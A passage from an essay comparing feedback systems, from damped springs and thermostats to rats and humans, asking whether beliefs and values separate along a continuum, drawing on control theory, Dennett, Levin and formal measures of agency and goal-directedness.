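His account as a whole is not well tested either, and he admits that innate drives are hard to identify by experiment. Slime Mold Time Mold suggested testing whether people prefer iodised salt, since a preference might reveal a governor for iodine. Byrnes replied that even if people liked it more when they were short of iodine, they might just have learned that they feel better after a certain taste. An innate want and a learned association would lead to the same choice, as they did for the dog that stopped barking.

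## What the cases share, and whether a continuous path joins them

In each of the eight systems, something returns to its earlier level after a small disturbance. Otherwise they differ a great deal.

| System | Can its beliefs be false? | Can beliefs and values change separately? | Does attributing them help? | Memory | Adjustable goal | Goals served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped spring | No | No | No | None | Only by moving or replacing parts | One at most |
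| Room thermostat | Yes, by its users' standards | In an electronic one | Very little | Position of the switch | Yes, with the dial | One |
| Steam-engine governor | Yes, by its users' standards | No | Very little | Only the lag of the arms | Only by replacing parts | One |
| Two-state regulator | Yes, on the observer's interpretation | Only in the observer's description | Very little | One contact, open or closed | Only by rewiring | One |
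| Bacterium | Yes, if evolution sets the standard | No, though memory and response can | A little, in explaining its receptors | Recent concentrations | No | One |
| Estimating controller | Yes, about the raft's position | Yes, if it stores them separately | Yes, when the goal changes | One running estimate | Yes, by changing the costs | One at a time |
| Rat | Yes | Yes, except in habits | Yes, in predicting the effect of spoiling a food | Long-lasting | Yes, through experience | Several |
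| Human being | Yes, and can find out | Mostly | Yes, a great deal | Long-lasting, and shared through language | Yes, through experience and argument | Very many |

Every system after the spring, even the simplest, has a state that can be called false by somebody's standard. Fewer systems have separate beliefs and values, and having more memory doesn't guarantee them. An electronic thermostat has separate parts for them and almost no memory, while a bacterium has a memory but no separate goal. The separation is most useful in the estimating controller, the rat and the human being, whose goals can change while what they have stored remains useful. Describing a system in terms of beliefs and values also helps most with these three, because we can use the description to predict what they will do after the goal changes.

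### Three claims about continuity

The claim that a continuous path leads from the spring to a human being has three possible meanings. The first is that someone could turn one system into another by varying its parameters smoothly. The second is that the degree to which the system has beliefs would rise smoothly along the way. The third is that no principled line divides systems that have beliefs from those that don't.

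Smooth parameters guarantee neither of the other two. Suppose you repeatedly release SilasBarta's mass from rest, with a slightly stronger damper each time. If the damping ratio is below 1, the mass crosses its resting position endlessly, in ever smaller swings. If the ratio is 1 or more, it never crosses. The line at 1 is principled, although nobody could see the behavior change there. At a ratio of 0.99, a mass released 10 cm from its resting position overshoots by less than the width of an atom.

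A smooth rise in degree doesn't rule out a line either. Someone who earns a pound more than the tax-free allowance owes a few pence, so the amount of tax rises from zero without a jump, but there is still a definite difference between people who owe tax and people who don't. Similarly, the systems in a series might have no beliefs up to some point and then have them to a gradually increasing degree.

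A series of cases can also lack both a principled dividing line and smooth change. A heap of sand grows by whole grains, but no particular grain makes it a heap.

### A path from no memory to some

The raft's controller provides a real path of this kind, though a short one. Keep the wind's variance and the cost of action at 1, so that the control gain K stays at 0.618. The motor's movement is then

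u(t) = (1 − L)(1 − K) u(t−1) − KL y(t).

If the receiver is perfect (V = 0), the filter gain L is 1 and the first term vanishes, leaving u(t) = −0.618 y(t). The controller then has no memory and pushes the raft back in proportion to its displacement, much as the spring does with the mass. The reading always equals the position, so it can't be wrong, any more than the spring's force can.

The table shows what happens as the receiver gets gradually worse and the engineer adjusts the filter to suit it. The *memory coefficient*, (1 − L)(1 − K), is the weight the controller gives to its own last movement. The last column gives the extra cost of using the best controller without memory, u = −ky, with k chosen to suit the receiver.

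| Sensor-noise variance V | Filter gain L | Memory coefficient | Weight on the reading, KL | Extra cost without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.618 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.004 | 0.612 | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.146 | 0.382 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.390 | 0.233 | 0.241 | 2.4% |

All these numbers change smoothly with V, and the raft stays under control throughout. Apart from new disturbances, its displacements shrink to 0.382 of their size each minute. Errors in the estimate shrink to 1 − L of their size each minute, which is only 0.61 even when V is 4.

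Yet although the path is continuous, the count of numbers that the best controller needs to store jumps from zero to one as soon as V rises above 0. The receiver's reading also becomes capable of error at exactly this point.

The change makes almost no difference at first. When V is 0.01, the receiver is typically wrong by 10 cm. If the motor moved the raft a metre last time, the controller's memory changes the next movement by about 4 mm. So a line can be sharp even if the systems just on either side of it don't differ in any way that matters.

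An engineer could also build a single device with a dial for V. It would contain a memory from the start, and at V = 0 it would multiply the stored number by zero. So what changes along the path is the least that any device must store to behave this way, and a particular device may contain more. The stored number may also be only the last movement rather than an estimate, so beliefs and values do not necessarily become separate at this point.

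### Getting from one controller to another

Zheng, Tang and Li (2021), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, asked more generally whether an engineer can get from any controller that stabilises a particular plant to any other by small adjustments, without losing control of the plant on the way. Each of these controllers can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its settings, and the engineer can do this if the points form a connected set. This matters because computer programs that improve a controller in small steps typically cannot jump across a gap in the set.

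They studied linear plants, and controllers that store as many numbers as it takes to describe the plant's state. In their main results, the current reading affects the controller's action only by changing those stored numbers. They proved that the stabilising controllers of this kind form either one connected piece or two.

One of their examples has two pieces. Leaving out the noise, the plant is x′ = x + u, so any displacement grows if nothing opposes it. The controller stores one number, z, and works by

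z′ = az + bx and u = cz.

The controller stabilises the plant exactly when a < −1 and bc < a. Since bc must be negative, b and c must have opposite signs. To change b from positive to negative, an engineer would have to go through b = 0, where the reading no longer affects the controller and the plant runs away.

The settings a = −2, b = 2, c = −2 work, and so do a = −2, b = −2, c = 2. These two controllers respond to the plant in the same way, because one stores the negative of the number that the other stores. But the controller halfway between them has b = 0 and c = 0, so it does nothing.

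Zheng and colleagues showed that whenever there are two pieces, relabelling the stored numbers turns each controller in one piece into a controller in the other that behaves identically. There is only one piece if the plant settles by itself, or if some controller with one fewer stored number could also stabilise it.

Controllers without memory can be much harder to connect, because the ones that stabilise a given plant may form a very large number of separate pieces. But Zheng and colleagues also report that if controllers can use both their memory and the current reading directly, as the raft's controller does, the stabilising ones always form a single piece. A controller without memory is the same as one whose memory is idle, so an engineer can move smoothly from one isolated memoryless controller to another by using memory along the way and then letting it fall idle again.

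These results support only the claim about smooth parameters. A single connected piece can contain both controllers that use a memory and controllers that don't, so connectedness doesn't show that the controllers are alike. Each result also concerns one linear plant at a time, and no theorem of this kind shows that a continuous path joins a raft to a rat.

### Dennett's enriched thermostat

Dennett's case for a continuum starts from what a thermostat's states are about. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) first allowed a simple thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then withdrew them because the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. An engineer could connect the same mechanism to different parts and use it to control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states concern the room's temperature only because of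 what someone has attached it to.

He then imagined giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. In his example, it also knows enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It has more to do as well, such as choosing the fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

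Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. The simple thermostat would not register a move from a room to a water tank, but the one with these additions would detect the change and respond. After enough additions, nobody can think of another place where the device would work, and Dennett says it then has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. He found "no magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world around it.

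His additions are substantial, though. He acknowledged that a general-purpose eye would require vast changes inside the device. Some of the additions also give it entirely new abilities. For example, the thermostat that works out that Winnipeg is cold in December draws at least one conclusion, while the simple thermostat draws none. Someone could therefore draw a line at several places in the series.

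Dennett can accept this, because he denied only that real belief begins at any one of these places. He thought any attempt to sort true believers from things we merely treat as believers would either never end or end in an arbitrary decision. Someone who wants a dividing line has to explain why drawing conclusions, say, matters more than having a second sense. For SilasBarta's question, there is a reason to prefer drawing conclusions, because a state that can combine with others has more than one use, which makes it worth keeping separate from any particular goal.

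Dennett also denied that belief depends only on the observer. He imagined Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, as an engineer can predict a thermostat's. They can predict how his fingers will move when he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But they miss a real pattern unless they also see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. A simple thermostat has far less of this kind of pattern, because it has only one way to turn on the heat. On this view, how useful it is to talk about a system's beliefs can vary by degrees and still be an objective fact about that system.

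### Levin's scale from clocks to people

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, the biologist Levin (2022) placed systems on a scale according to the best way to change what they do. To change a mechanical clock, you have to alter its parts. If a device has a set point, you can change that without knowing how the device will reach it. You can train an animal with rewards and punishments while knowing even less about its workings. A person may change her plans because of a good argument. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* describes the same range, from rewiring through changing set points and training to reasoning in language.

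According to Levin, we have to find out by experiment where a system belongs on this scale. In his example, a trainer can use rewards to teach a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts, although we are far from being able to do this by controlling its neurons one by one. But supposing that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold adds nothing, because ordinary thermodynamics predicts just as much.

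Levin gave two main arguments against a sharp line. The first is that evolution and growth are gradual, so it is implausible that parents without true cognition ever had a child with it, or that an embryo suddenly acquires true preferences. The second is that engineers can build intermediate forms. They can already combine robots with living cells, and Levin expects that they will be able to do so in any proportion, so he sees no percentage of cells at which true cognition would begin.

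The argument from evolution is good evidence against a sudden leap in ability, but an animal's structure can still change all at once. A mutation can copy a whole gene in a single generation, and the copy may have little effect for a long time. Similarly, the raft's controller goes from storing no numbers to storing one at a point where the stored number is almost useless.

The argument from hybrids is weaker, because a mixture of two working systems may not have an ability between theirs. In the example from Zheng and colleagues, a controller halfway between two good ones was useless. A robot that is half living cells might think roughly half as well as a brain, or not at all, and we can't tell which from its composition.

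*Towards origins of virtual artificial life* adopts Levin's scale and concludes that more persuadable systems have more agency. This is true only if "persuadable" refers to which methods of persuasion work on a system, not how easily they work. A man who does whatever he's told is easier to persuade than his stubborn sister, but he doesn't have more agency.

The bacterium also fits the scale poorly. An experimenter can steer it with aspartate, and Levin groups control by signals with animals, above devices with set points. But nobody can change what the bacterium swims towards by adjusting a stored goal, the way we can reset a thermostat. A system can therefore reach a later stage without going through an earlier one.

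### Differences of degree and branching paths

Even if Dennett and Levin are right that there is no sharp line, it doesn't follow that thermostats are much like people. Dennett himself stressed that the differences, though all of degree, are so great that understanding the inside of a simple system tells us very little about the inside of a human being. This is discouraging for SilasBarta's project, because even if a continuous path joins simple systems to people, understanding the simple systems may not explain the people.

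The systems in the table also can't be ranked in a single order. The electronic thermostat has an adjustable goal but no memory, while the bacterium has a memory but no adjustable goal, so neither is more advanced overall. Levin likewise warned that his scale is not a ladder of evolutionary progress, and that cognition is a set of capacities that can vary in many ways rather than a single quantity.

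So the answer to SilasBarta's question, at what point the distinction starts to form, depends on the route. An electronic thermostat already has a separate goal, and an engineer can later add a filter and a heat-loss equation to give it an estimate. On the raft's path, memory comes first, and a separate estimate and rule come only if someone builds the controller that way. In animals, a memory of past conditions was useful long before anything like a rat's changeable liking for sugar evolved.

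### Agent or device

If agency comes in degrees, we might hope to measure it. McGregor and colleagues think such work should include simple devices even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack something important, because a good theory should explain in what sense thermostats behave as though they were agents.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculated the probability that a system is an agent, given how it behaves. In their terms, a *device* follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an *agent* does whatever best achieves some goal. Every system fits descriptions of both kinds, so the calculation compares how well they predict what the system does. If P(moves | agent) is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed moves, and P(moves | device) is the same for the device descriptions, then

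P(agent) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

This assumes that the two were equally likely at the start.

They tested it on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move based on what was in front of it and its previous move. An agent took the shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from occasional mistakes.

| What the triangle did | Verdict |
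|---|---|
| Went in circles for 25 steps | Device, by more than 200 million to one |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent, by about 940 to one |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent, by almost 100,000 to one |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The slow route gave stronger evidence of agency than the direct one because it was much longer and the balloon was hard to reach by just reacting to whatever lay ahead.

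Orseau and colleagues discussed Dennett's view of the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance, though they didn't score one themselves. They placed it on a "knife edge", because "if the temperature is below the set level, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the set level". In the most general version of their method, each extra bit in a description's length halves its initial weight. If both descriptions predict the thermostat's behaviour perfectly and the one with a goal is one bit shorter, the odds stay at two to one for an agent, however long anyone watches.

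A result of two-thirds would measure how strongly an observer should prefer one kind of description, not how much of an agent the thermostat is. It also depends on which descriptions she considers. The circling triangle was classified as a device partly because the only goals on the list were balloons. If the list had included going round in circles, the result could have been different. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

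### How far a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a measure that does give a degree. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n options, let U(d, s) be the expected utility of option d in situation s. The predicted probability of d is

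π(d | s) = e^(βU(d, s)) / Σ e^(βU(d′, s)), summed over all the options d′.

The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the best option becomes nearly certain. The score is the average of

ln π(d | s) − ln(1/n)

over the choices that the system actually makes, using whichever β predicts them best.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese four times in five, the best β is ln 2, which gives the correct choice a probability of 0.8. The score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

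For this mouse, the score equals the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's movement. A score of 0.19 is 0.28 bits, and 0.69 is 1 bit. The score also has the same weakness that mutual information had in the case of the friend who always lies. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could give such behaviour a negative score.

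They didn't score a thermostat either, but its score is easy to calculate. Suppose a thermostat decides every minute whether to run the heater, and its goal is for the room to be nearer to 20 degrees a minute later. Suppose also that heating always achieves this in a cool room and leaving the heater off always achieves it in a warm one. A thermostat that never makes a mistake scores 0.69 for each decision, as much as the perfect mouse, and about 1,000 over a day of 1,440 decisions.

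A thermostat's score can pass a mouse's by evening without the thermostat being more of an agent. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of *evidence* that a system pursues a goal, and a longer series of decisions can provide more evidence. A doorstop scores zero because it has only one option. This measure improves on definitions that attribute a belief and a goal to everything, but somebody still has to decide what a system's options are. To score the spring, an observer would first have to list forces it might have exerted but didn't.

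Easy goals also provide less evidence. In a test on a small grid, a simulated agent had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the target from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, the best possible agent scored lower for the goal of reaching it, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. But the agent still went to the nearest target squares, so it scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching those.

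One of their theorems shows that if a choice can affect one thing only through another, the system scores at least as high for goals about the nearer thing as for goals about the further one. In the thermostat with the candle under it, the heater affects the metal strip only by warming the room, so for any single decision the thermostat scores at least as high for controlling the room's temperature as for controlling the strip's. This measure therefore doesn't support the claim that the thermostat only wants to control its own temperature.

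MacDermott and colleagues describe several limits of this score. It depends heavily on which variables the observer includes. If the goal can be about the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score. A system may also score low because the observer did not measure what it was pursuing. The score also depends on the situations the system encounters, so two systems that differ only in their first move may end up in different surroundings and get very different scores.

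Neither measure depends on what goes on inside a system. Each would therefore give the same score to the raft's two controllers, which store different estimates but behave alike.
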